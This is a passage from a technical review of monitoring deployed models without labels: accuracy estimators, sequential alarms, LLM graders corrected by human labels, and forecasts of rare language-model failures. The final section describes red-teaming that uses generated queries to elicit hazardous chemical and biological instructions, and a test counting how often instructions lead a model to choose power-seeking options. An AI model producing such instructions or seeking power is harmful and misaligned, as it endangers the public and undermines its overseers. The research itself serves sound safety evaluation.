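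Differences in calibration probably explain most of the contrast with Garg and colleagues' results. The artificial problems were simple enough for most models to stay nearly calibrated, whereas image classifiers often become overconfident on unfamiliar images. Across all models and degrees of shift, the error of the average-confidence estimate rose almost in proportion to the calibration error, with a correlation of 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the curved one. But an operator without labels can't calculate the calibration error on new data, and so can't tell in advance which estimator will do better.

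Two of the paper's four authors work at NannyML, whose monitoring software uses an accuracy estimate identical to average confidence. All of the evidence is also artificial, because the researchers knew of no real tabular datasets in which the inputs had shifted while the right answers stayed the same. They say every dataset in a recent benchmark of shifts in tabular data contains concept drift, which breaks the calibration assumption. This is discouraging for hospitals, because patient records are also tabular.

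### Using the spread of answers

A model can be confident about every case and still give nearly all of them the same answer, which may be a sign of low accuracy. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested whether dispersity, the spread of answers across classes, helps to estimate accuracy. They compared 12 measures, six based on confidence, two on dispersity and four on both.

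The best was the nuclear norm. It arranges the model's probabilities in a table with one row for each of n cases and one column for each of k classes, and adds up the table's singular values σ_j, which measure how strongly the rows vary in different directions:

$$N=\frac{\sum_j \sigma_j}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

With two cases and two classes, N is 1 if the model is fully confident and assigns the cases to different classes, 0.71 if it is fully confident and assigns both to the same class, and 0.5 if it gives every class a 50% probability. Average confidence is 100% in the first two situations, so it can't distinguish them.

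Deng and colleagues measured how closely each quantity followed true accuracy across many shifted image datasets, using R², which is 1 when a straight line fits perfectly. The average R² was 0.86 for average confidence, 0.89 for thresholded confidence and 0.98 for the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm's advantage was largest for certain models. For one network tested on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage, R² was 0.41 for thresholded confidence and 0.97 for the nuclear norm.

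An estimator that is always 10 points too high has an R² of 1, so a high R² doesn't mean that the accuracy estimates are right. To convert the nuclear norm into an accuracy, an operator also needs labelled data from several shifts to fit a line relating the two. Deng and colleagues fitted such lines on artificially damaged images, and natural datasets fell close to them. This is encouraging evidence that artificial shifts can stand in for natural ones, at least for images.

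The same measures can rank several models by accuracy on new data, but how well they did so depended heavily on the kind of shift. Thresholded confidence had a rank correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on a re-collected version of ImageNet, but only 0.11, close to random order, on tissue slides that models had to check for tumours. The nuclear norm reached 0.94 on the ImageNet version and 0.77 on the slides.

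Measures based on dispersity can fail when the true answers are unevenly spread across classes. When Deng and colleagues made some image classes much rarer than others, the nuclear norm became unreliable once the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence and difference of confidences still tracked accuracy. The hospital has about 11% as many patients with sepsis as without it, which is well below that 40% threshold.

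Zang and colleagues faced a similar imbalance in radar, where most echoes come from background clutter and few from targets. Changes in clutter can make a detector favour one answer. Average confidence doesn't reflect this, so they argue that average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy. Their method compares the detector's output probabilities with the labels in the training data, and calculates the least probability that would have to move between classes to make the two distributions match. The more that has to move, the lower the estimated accuracy. They also developed a version that limits the influence of unusual outputs. On a public set of radar measurements, they report that both versions outperformed the usual methods at several degrees of shift.

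This comparison works best if the true mix of classes hasn't changed. Suppose sepsis rises from 10% to 20% of patients, and a perfect system detects every case. Its outputs no longer match the mix of classes in the training labels, so the method estimates errors that don't exist. The method can also miss real errors. If 10 of 100 patients have sepsis and a system confidently flags 10 healthy patients instead, its outputs match the training mix exactly, so the estimated error is zero although the system is wrong about 20 patients.

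### Estimating how often the inputs have shifted

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, split the problem in two. A detector estimates how many inputs are unlike the training data, and labelled tests supply the model's accuracy on ordinary and on shifted inputs. If p is the share of shifted inputs, the estimated accuracy is

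$$\hat A=(1-p)\,A_{ordinary}+p\,A_{shifted}$$

Detectors make mistakes, so the share of inputs they flag can differ from p. The researchers correct for this with the formula that gave the sepsis rate under label shift, replacing alerts with flags and septic patients with shifted inputs.

One of the datasets contains animal photographs from automatic cameras. A model was 87% accurate on ordinary validation photographs and 31% accurate on shifted photographs, which came from other cameras. Suppose a detector flags 80% of shifted photographs and 10% of ordinary ones, and it now flags 30% of all photographs. Then p, the estimated share of shifted photographs, is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 29%, and the estimated accuracy is 0.29 × 31% + 0.71 × 87%, or 71%.

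The researchers tested the method on five image datasets by mixing ordinary and shifted inputs in different proportions. Its accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. They compared these estimates with simply assuming that accuracy stayed at its pre-release value. The method usually did no better than this assumption when few inputs had shifted, but its errors were often ten or more times smaller when many had.

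Their results depend on choosing a suitable detector. They tried up to six on each dataset and used the most accurate. A detector based on the model's confidence was the best on one set of everyday photographs, where it averaged 90% accuracy across ordinary and shifted inputs, but its accuracy was only 63% on a set of office objects. The best detector for the office objects was 89% accurate there but close to guessing on the everyday photographs. An operator with no labelled examples of the coming shift couldn't know which detector to use.

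The method also treats all shifted inputs as equally difficult. In a test on bowel images, a model that outlines polyps succeeded on 87% of ordinary images, but on 71%, 74% and 33% of images from three other sources. If an operator calibrated the method on the 74% source, and the images in service were then half ordinary and half from the 33% source, the method would estimate an accuracy of about 80% even with a perfect detector. The true accuracy would be 60%.

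Most of the tests also used batches in which all the inputs had shifted or none had. Errors were much larger when the researchers mixed shifted and unshifted inputs within a batch. Such mixtures are likely in a hospital, where a patient from the closed cancer centre may arrive between two ordinary admissions.

### Confident mistakes

All of these methods can give a high accuracy estimate for a model that makes wrong predictions with high confidence. For example, the accuracy of the logistic regression on the curved problem fell from 80.1% before the shift to 51.8% after it, little better than chance. The average confidence estimate was off by 26.8 points, so it must have stayed near 79%. For a batch of 500, the formula gives a 95% interval of at most about 4 points either side of the estimate. That interval covers chance variation but not the loss of calibration, so it gave no sign of the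 drop.

This model had a calibration error of only 0.1% before the shift. A straight line can't follow a curved boundary, so the model probably couldn't separate easy cases from hard ones, and its confidence stayed about the same when hard cases became more common. Good calibration in testing is therefore not enough, because confidence also has to fall when cases get harder.

Other checks might not have helped. Average confidence and difference of confidences gave nearly the same wrong estimate, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Kivimäki and colleagues recommend an additional monitor for inputs unlike anything in the training data, but the training data here already included plenty of hard cases. A monitor that compared the whole mix of cases would have detected the shift, but it would have detected the same shift for gradient boosting, whose accuracy fell by only 5 points.

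Thresholded confidence overestimates accuracy when wrong answers above the confidence threshold outnumber correct answers below it. Garg and colleagues give an example of a classifier that uses one reliable measurement and one misleading one. The estimate stays exact when the misleading measurement becomes less informative, but it can be too high when the new data cover a narrower range of the reliable measurement.

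The hospital's wider definition of sepsis would not change any of the estimates either, because the charts stay the same. Kivimäki and colleagues therefore advise using confidence-based estimates only where an operator can expect no concept drift.

### Models that write text

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Even in Garg and colleagues' tests on reviews and comments, a small language model sorted the text into classes. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that write longer outputs, turning questions in ordinary English into SQL, the language of database queries.

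Their method, MetaEvaluator, learns from other models whose accuracy is already known:

1. Run a pool of reference models on many labelled datasets and record their accuracy.
2. For each model and dataset, measure how far the model's internal representations differ from those on its own training data, using three statistical distances.
3. Train a small neural network to predict accuracy from these distances and from a short list of numbers that describes each model.
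4. For a new model, adjust only that list, using labelled datasets, and then predict its accuracy on unlabelled data.

Some commercial models return only text, not their internal representations. For these models, the researchers used a separate language model to convert the text outputs into numbers and measured the distances between those numbers. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

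| Method | Open text-to-SQL models | Image classifiers | Large language models through text outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 15.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Thresholded confidence | 17.7 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Average accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets | 9.7 | 9.7 | Not reported |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The last column includes three commercial models from late 2025. MetaEvaluator's error was 4.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 4.6 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 4.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Estimates with errors of this size can be used to reject a poor model, but they aren't precise enough to monitor a good one. For example, if a system fails on 2% of queries, an estimate that is typically wrong by 4.7 points can't show whether that rate has doubled.

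Thresholded confidence did far worse on images here than in Garg and colleagues' tests, where its error on shifted ImageNet photographs was below 5 points. The two studies used different models and shifts, so the error on one benchmark is a poor guide to the error on another. The result for text-only models is also hard to interpret, because thresholded confidence normally needs the model's own probabilities, but here the researchers gave every method the same measurements derived from text.

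MetaEvaluator needs no labels for the new data but a great many for its reference data. Pham and colleagues generated about 3.4 million database questions and 2.5 million images, and trained on samples of 10,000 examples each. The error also depends on how well the reference models and data cover the new situation. It rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points when the reference pool included less than a quarter of the model designs in the test, and to 6.8 points when the researchers cut data coverage to a quarter or less.

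Database queries are easier to judge than most writing, because a program can run a query and compare the result with the correct one. Estimating the failure rate of a language model that writes discharge summaries first requires a definition of a failed summary. Kivimäki and colleagues' definitions cover any output that a fixed procedure can mark as acceptable or not, and the confidence can come from a second model that predicts whether the procedure will accept the output. If the second model's probabilities are calibrated, their average is a valid estimate of the share of acceptable summaries.

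The other methods are harder to apply to free text. The nuclear norm and the radar method need a fixed list of classes, which free text doesn't have. The disagreement method needs someone to decide whether two differently worded summaries mean the same thing. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest applying their method to language models by using guardrails (filters that flag forbidden or unusual requests) as the detectors, but they haven't tested this.

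For the discharge summaries, average confidence is probably the easiest method to try. Doctors would mark a sample of summaries, and developers would train the second model on their verdicts. The second model could still miss a kind of error that did not appear in the sample. For example, if a manufacturer lowers a drug's maximum dose and the language model keeps recommending the old one, the second model may still rate those summaries as acceptable.

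## Tests of monitoring methods that use few, late or no labels

Label-free accuracy estimates depend on assumptions that an operator can't check, so a hospital may prefer to have doctors verify some outcomes. Suppose the sepsis alert failed for 2% of patients before release, and doctors now review 20 randomly chosen charts a day. A monitor is a rule for deciding, as their findings come in, whether to raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. An alarm is false if performance hasn't fallen enough to matter. The hospital can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it then has to wait longer for a true alarm or pay for more reviews.

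### How many labels an alarm needs

The simplest plan is a single test after a fixed number of reviews. To detect a rise in the failure rate from p₀ to p₁, the engineers need about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

randomly chosen labels. The 1.64 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

| Rise in the failure rate per patient | Labels needed | Time at 20 labels a day |
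|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 390 | 20 days |
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 70 days |
| 2% to 2.5% | 5,200 | 260 days |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 400 days |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 28,600 | Nearly 4 years |

Detecting the same relative rise in failure rate takes about 20 times as many labels for a system that fails a twentieth as often, so a decline is harder to notice in a more reliable system.

The hospital can also detect a rise sooner by accepting a higher chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 680 labels, or 34 days, if it accepts a 20% chance, and about 2,200 labels, or 110 days, if it accepts only 1%. Any delay in getting labels adds to these times.

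These figures also assume that the engineers know the old failure rate exactly and run the test only once. A hospital worried about its patients will want to look at the results before the 70 days are over.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

If the engineers run a separate 5% test on each day's charts, they can expect about 18 false alarms a year and have a 79% chance of at least one in the first 30 days. Pooling all the charts since release makes successive results more alike, so false alarms build up more slowly, but the chance of at least one still approaches 100% if the engineers keep testing indefinitely.

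Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated data with a true average of 60% and calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound that should exceed that average at most 10% of the time. The bound met this target when they checked each sequence once. When they kept checking as each sequence grew to 1,000 observations, the share of sequences with at least one wrong bound quickly passed 10%.

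One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. If the first test gets half of it, the second a quarter, and so on, the permitted chance of a false alarm on day 30 is about 1 in 21 billion, so only overwhelming evidence can trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that with this division the bound doesn't tighten as data accumulate. Dividing the 5% more evenly helps but still wastes evidence, because the correction doesn't account for successive tests sharing most of their data.

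### Bounds that hold on every day at once

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each new observation. With 95% probability, every bound in the series is correct, so the engineers can check as often as they like.

One way to construct such bounds is through betting. Suppose the engineers start with an imaginary $1 and bet against the claim that the failure rate is at most 2%. Each failure multiplies their money by 1.5, and each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the failure rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

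$$0.02\times1.5+0.98\times\frac{0.97}{0.98}=1$$

so they neither gain nor lose on average. If the rate is lower, they lose. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 to 1 in 20. An alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring lasts. To get a lower bound on the failure rate, the engineers run a similar bet against every possible rate and rule out each rate whose bet reaches $20.

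If the true rate is 3%, this bet takes about 1,400 labels on average to reach $20, close to the size of the single planned test. If the rate is 6%, it takes about 220 labels, or 11 days, whereas the planned test would still need all 1,400. The bet works best for detecting a rise to exactly 3%, and methods that don't assume a particular rise need somewhat more data.

### An alarm for harmful shifts only

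Engineers don't know the old failure rate exactly either. Podkopaev and Ramdas deal with both uncertainties in three steps:

1. From labelled test cases, calculate an upper bound U on the failure rate before release.
2. As new labels arrive, update a lower bound L_t on the average failure rate since monitoring began, using a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε, where ε is the largest rise that the operator will tolerate.

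Suppose the true rise is within the tolerance ε. If both bounds are correct, then L_t ≤ current average rate ≤ old rate + ε ≤ U + ε, so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

This guarantee doesn't assume covariate shift or label shift, and it holds even if the inputs and right answers keep changing during monitoring. But it requires independent cases and labels that represent the cases in service. If doctors verify only the patients they already suspect of having sepsis, the lower bound applies to those patients, not the whole hospital.

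A larger pre-release test also lets the monitor detect smaller increases in the failure rate. If the sepsis alert failed for 20 of 1,000 test patients, U is about 3.1%. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the monitor raises an alarm only when the lower bound passes 4.1%, so it would probably never detect a rise from 2% to 3.5%. With the same failure rate in a test on 100,000 patients, U falls to about 2.1% and the alarm threshold to 3.1%.

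In their main simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used two overlapping classes and varied how common each was. Before release, the harder class made up 25% of cases and the classifier's error was about 13%. They counted a rise of more than 5 percentage points as harmful. With the harder class at 75% of cases, the error would be about 26%. They ran 250 repetitions at each of 20 class mixes, with up to 2,000 labelled cases per repetition. Bounds that adapt to the variability of the data detected more of the harmful shifts, and sooner, than a standard bound that ignores it. In another simulation, the harder class became more common in steps, and the monitor consistently detected the harmful rise in average error.

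They also tested neural networks on altered images. One network read handwritten digits. With a tolerance of 10 points, moving the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm, although people would consider this the least harmful change tested. Motion blur and a zigzag drawn across the image did not trigger it. In a second test, a network returned sets of possible labels for photographs, and only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would have raised an alarm in all of these cases.

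Conformal test martingales, an earlier approach, also use betting, but the bets are against the claim that the data stream is not changing. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, they failed to detect a harmful shift that was already present when monitoring began, because the data did not change after that. They also reacted similarly to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. After a shift, the evidence of change can shrink as the new conditions become normal. These martingales are therefore more useful for detecting change than for deciding whether the failure rate is still acceptable.

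Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor can be slow to detect a rise in failures after a long good period, because it tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began. If the failure rate stays at 2% for 300 days and then jumps to 6%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 3%, even if every patient gets a label.

As a remedy, the paper describes starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then covers the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ steps if each test has a false-alarm chance of δ. With a new test each day and δ at 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 days. To guarantee an average of 1,000 days, δ has to be 0.1%, which means waiting for the imaginary money to reach $1,000. Against a known old rate of 2%, the earlier bet would then take about 480 labels, or 24 days, to detect the jump to 6%.

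### Correcting an automatic grader

An operator with too few human labels may use a language model to grade every output. The model makes mistakes, but humans can check a random sample of its grades and use the errors they find to correct the total. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to write discharge summaries, and an automatic grader flags 4.0% of them as unacceptable. Doctors check 500 summaries at random. The grader flagged 4.2% of these, and the doctors reject 3.0%. The grader's rate is 1.2 points too high on the checked cases, so the estimated failure rate is

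$$4.0\% + (3.0\% - 4.2\%) = 2.8\%$$

The correction removes the grader's average error without assuming anything about how the grader works. It can't correct the doctors' errors, because their verdicts define a failure.

The precision depends on how often the grader and the doctors disagree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts:

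$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{d-(p-\theta)^2}{n}$$

Here N is the number of summaries that only the grader has judged, n is the number that doctors have checked, p is the grader's flagging rate, θ is the true failure rate and d is the share of summaries on which the grader and the doctors disagree. When N is large, the first term is close to zero, and the doctors' sample determines the precision.

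In the example, the grader flagged 21 of the 500 checked summaries and the doctors rejected 15. Either a good grader or a poor one could produce these totals. The table gives the estimate's standard error (its typical error from chance) in percentage points.

| Overlap between grader and doctors | Doctors' labels alone | Prediction-powered inference | With the best weight on the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
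| 13 summaries rejected by both | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 9 summaries rejected by both | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With the poor grader, the basic method is less precise than ignoring the grader altogether. The last column uses PPI++, a refinement that multiplies the grader's verdicts by a weight λ, which it estimates from the checked cases. The best weight, when the unchecked sample is very large, is

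$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{doctors' verdict},\ \text{grader's verdict})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{grader's verdict})}$$

PPI++ gives the good grader a weight of about 0.6 and the poor one about 0.4. A useless grader gets a weight near zero, so with enough labels PPI++ is at least as precise as an estimate from the doctors' labels alone.

### Comparisons of the variants

Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose calibrating the grader on the human labels first. For the good grader above, doctors reject 13 of the 21 flagged summaries (62%) and 2 of the 479 others (0.4%). Applying these rates to all summaries gives

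$$0.04\times62\%+0.96\times0.42\%\approx2.9\%$$

They prove that this linear calibration gives nearly the same estimate as PPI++ in large samples. If the grader gives a score instead of a yes or no, they can also fit a rising curve of any shape from the score to the failure rate. In large samples, the resulting estimate has the smallest variance of any method that keeps the order of the scores. They report that, in simulations and on real data, the calibrated versions often beat basic prediction-powered inference and match or beat PPI++.

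*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) includes a test on bicycle-hire records in which most of the reduction in error came from starting with a good predictor. Basic prediction-powered inference, using a predictor trained on other data, had 16% to 21% of the mean squared error of using the labels alone. Adapting that predictor to the new labels lowered the error to 7% to 14%. A variant that trained its predictor from scratch on the few available labels had 75% to 91%.

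Language-model graders often help much less. In a test with 100 to 500 human labels, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement from PPI++, because the model's preferences correlated weakly with those of humans. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used 30 human labels to evaluate a search system. Adding a grader reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human labels without a grader. Using 3,000 graded queries worked almost as well as using 60,000. In a production test of three versions of a search system, the grader's scores alone couldn't distinguish the versions because it overrated all of them. Correcting the estimates with 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, made it possible to tell the versions apart.

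*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that prediction-powered inference sometimes does worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15 labels. When failures are rare, even several hundred labels may not be enough. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no failures. The doctors could then correct for the grader's false alarms but would learn almost nothing about the failures it misses.

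*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a different method, which resembles the correction for label shift. It estimates the grader's error rates from human labels, then adjusts a test on the grader's verdicts to account for those errors. The test's limit on false conclusions holds for small samples as well as large ones.

An ordinary prediction-powered interval is valid for one analysis at a planned time, so recalculating it every day produces extra false alarms, just as a daily significance test does. The doctors also have to keep checking new summaries, because the grader's error rate can change.

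### Choosing which cases to label

A grader can also help the hospital choose which summaries its doctors check. A random sample of 500 includes only about 20 summaries that the grader flagged, although those are the most uncertain. If the doctors instead check about 120 flagged summaries and 380 others, and the engineers weight each group by its share of all summaries, the standard error for the good grader falls from 0.53 to 0.36 points. Random checking without a grader would need more than 2,000 labels to match that.

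The doctors still have to check many unflagged summaries. In this example they reject only 0.4% of the unflagged summaries, but these make up 96% of all summaries and contain about one in seven of all failures. Checking only flagged summaries would miss those failures, as well as any new kind of failure that the grader doesn't recognise.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies how to divide human labels among several questions. The division depends mainly on how much the human answers to each question still vary after subtracting the language model's weighted predictions. Human labels help most on questions where this variation is large, even if the model's average answer looks reasonable.

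The statistics become harder if engineers use earlier verdicts to choose which case to check next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier answers, although some recent methods relax this assumption. Its method handles adaptive choices when people compare pairs of language models to rank them. A hospital that wants a simple guarantee can decide in advance what share of flagged and unflagged summaries to check, then choose at random within each group.

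### Watching for disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M that needs no labels after release. Its final layer represents a range of plausible models instead of one. These models should mostly agree with the main prediction on familiar inputs, but may not on unfamiliar ones.

To set the alarm threshold, the researchers drew 1,000 samples of ordinary cases. For each sample, they generated 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and recorded the highest rate of disagreement with the main model. Once deployed, D3M repeats this process on a new batch of cases and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above the 90th percentile of the recorded rates. This should produce false alarms on about 10% of ordinary batches.

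The table shows how often D3M detected three shifts that reduce accuracy, averaged over ten training runs.

| Shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Small photographs, collected again | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

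An earlier method, Detectron, did better than D3M in most of the tests with 20 or 50 cases, but it requires keeping the training data and adjusting models during monitoring. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart patients in batches of 50.

These detection rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly for how well they detected the shift being tested, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with false-alarm rates below 10%, and left out the others. An operator could do the same by checking each run for false alarms before release. But even at a 10% rate, a hospital that checks one batch a day would get about 36 false alarms a year.

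The researchers also used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on earlier patients lost little accuracy between 2018 and 2021, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods detected the change. A simple chart of patients' ages would also have revealed this shift.

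D3M's mathematical guarantee applies to an idealised version of the method that searches all models with a low enough error on the old data. It assumes that there are only two possible answers and that the right answer for a given input doesn't change. Under these assumptions, the chance of a false alarm stays near the chosen level if the training set is large enough. But if alternative models already disagree as much on old inputs as they can on new ones, the detection rate stays low no matter how many cases arrive. This is less likely when the main model is more accurate.

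More disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean more failures. The theorems define a harmful shift as one that lets some plausible model disagree with the main model more often than before. Nguyen and colleagues show that such a shift raises the failure rate if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the difference between the old and new input distributions and ε is the model's original error. But an inequality in the same proof shows that disagreement between two fixed models can't rise by more than κ. The condition can therefore hold only if κ and ε are both zero, which means that the input distribution hasn't changed. Since the theory doesn't establish that an alarm means more failures, operators should treat an alarm as a reason to collect labels.

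### Reproducing observed changes on old data

Engineers sometimes know what has changed but not how much harm it does. For example, if a hospital's laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, engineers can convert the lactate values in old charts with verified outcomes to the new units and run the sepsis score again. They can then estimate the effect of the change from the rise in failures on these charts, before any new outcomes arrive.

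*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. The method separates changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, because either can cause the same change in recorded inputs. For example, a music service might record less listening because customers have lost interest or because its software failed to load their activity. Only the loss of interest makes customers more likely to cancel.

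One method reproduces each known fault in old labelled data. It reweights the old cases to match the current population, using only variables that the faults haven't affected. Engineers then run the model on the altered data and compare its outputs with the old labels to see how often it is right. To estimate the benefit of repairing one fault, they repeat the test without that fault and compare the results.

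The researchers simulated missing data, stale data and changed data formats in 12 benchmark datasets and three other cases. The table gives the mean error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points for some of these tests.

| Data and simulated fault | Assuming no change | Reweighting alone, using the faulty inputs | Reproducing faults and population change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 benchmark datasets, missing data | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
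| Music subscriptions, missing data | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Music subscriptions, stale data | 12.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Loans, missing data | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Loans, changed formats | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The combined method did best in every row, but it wasn't always the best on other measures of performance, and its errors are too large to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 3% one. In tests with four faults at once, its estimates became more accurate as engineers identified more of them. All the faults were simulated. The researchers also assumed that engineers identified faults correctly, so these tests don't measure how well the method works when engineers misdiagnose a problem.

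An illustrative example with the music service covered 12 weeks, and labels arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the method correctly indicated that a large failure in loading customer profiles did little harm and that repairing a change in payment categories would help most. In week 12, restoring the stale listening data would have made the model slightly worse on the chosen measure. Ranking repairs by the size of each data fault would have put the wrong problems first.

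The method missed the sharpest drop in performance, which came in week 8. Cancellations had nearly doubled since the week before, and Leest and colleagues couldn't establish why. The drop was present even without the simulated faults, and nothing the engineers were tracking reproduced it on the old data. Verified outcomes would have revealed it, but only about five weeks later.

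## Forecasts of language-model failure rates checked against later use

Monitoring can detect a rise in failures only after it has begun, whereas a forecaster states the failure rate beforehand, so the forecast can be checked later. Two groups have made such forecasts for large language models. One, mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, used a small test to predict how a model would respond to thousands of further queries of the same kind. The other, at OpenAI, predicted how often a new model would misbehave after replacing the current one, and then measured the rates in real use.

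### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test of 1,000 queries without a failure is evidence for a failure rate below about 3 per 1,000, but developers of popular models handle billions of queries a day and care about much rarer failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query, repeated 10,000 times, might produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that both produced refusals in the test can have very different elicitation probabilities.

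If a model answers n queries once each, and query i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A few of the riskiest queries often account for much of this. The method therefore predicts how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
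3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

In symbols, with a and b as the slope and intercept of the line,

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,\qquad \psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

(The paper's version of the middle formula has the wrong sign for b.)

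The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three curves. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel curve, for which ln S(ψ) is nearly straight at high scores. They give a reason to expect this curve but don't prove that it applies, so the evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

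Suppose 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 1,000,000, and 1 in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. Someone who repeated the riskiest of the 100,000 queries a few hundred times would probably get a harmful answer, even from a model that looked safe in the test.

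To test the method, the researchers took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each, meant to draw out instructions. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and made predictions for up to 500,000, reusing queries for the largest numbers. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so "19-fold" means a typical forecast was 19 times too high or too low.

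| Quantity forecast | Line fitted to the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the later queries | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The tail method beats the baseline, but its errors are still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of 10. If that figure and the 47-fold average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. The typical error fell from about 105-fold with 100 test queries to about 22-fold with 1,000. The tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter because they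 give developers false confidence.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 whole answers per query and checked them for a keyword. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were then typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. Part of the improvement may come from the narrower range of probabilities, since 100 samples are too few to estimate a probability much below 1%. In another test, the researchers predicted how many of the instructions that companies might give a model would lead it to choose options such as seeking power. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11.

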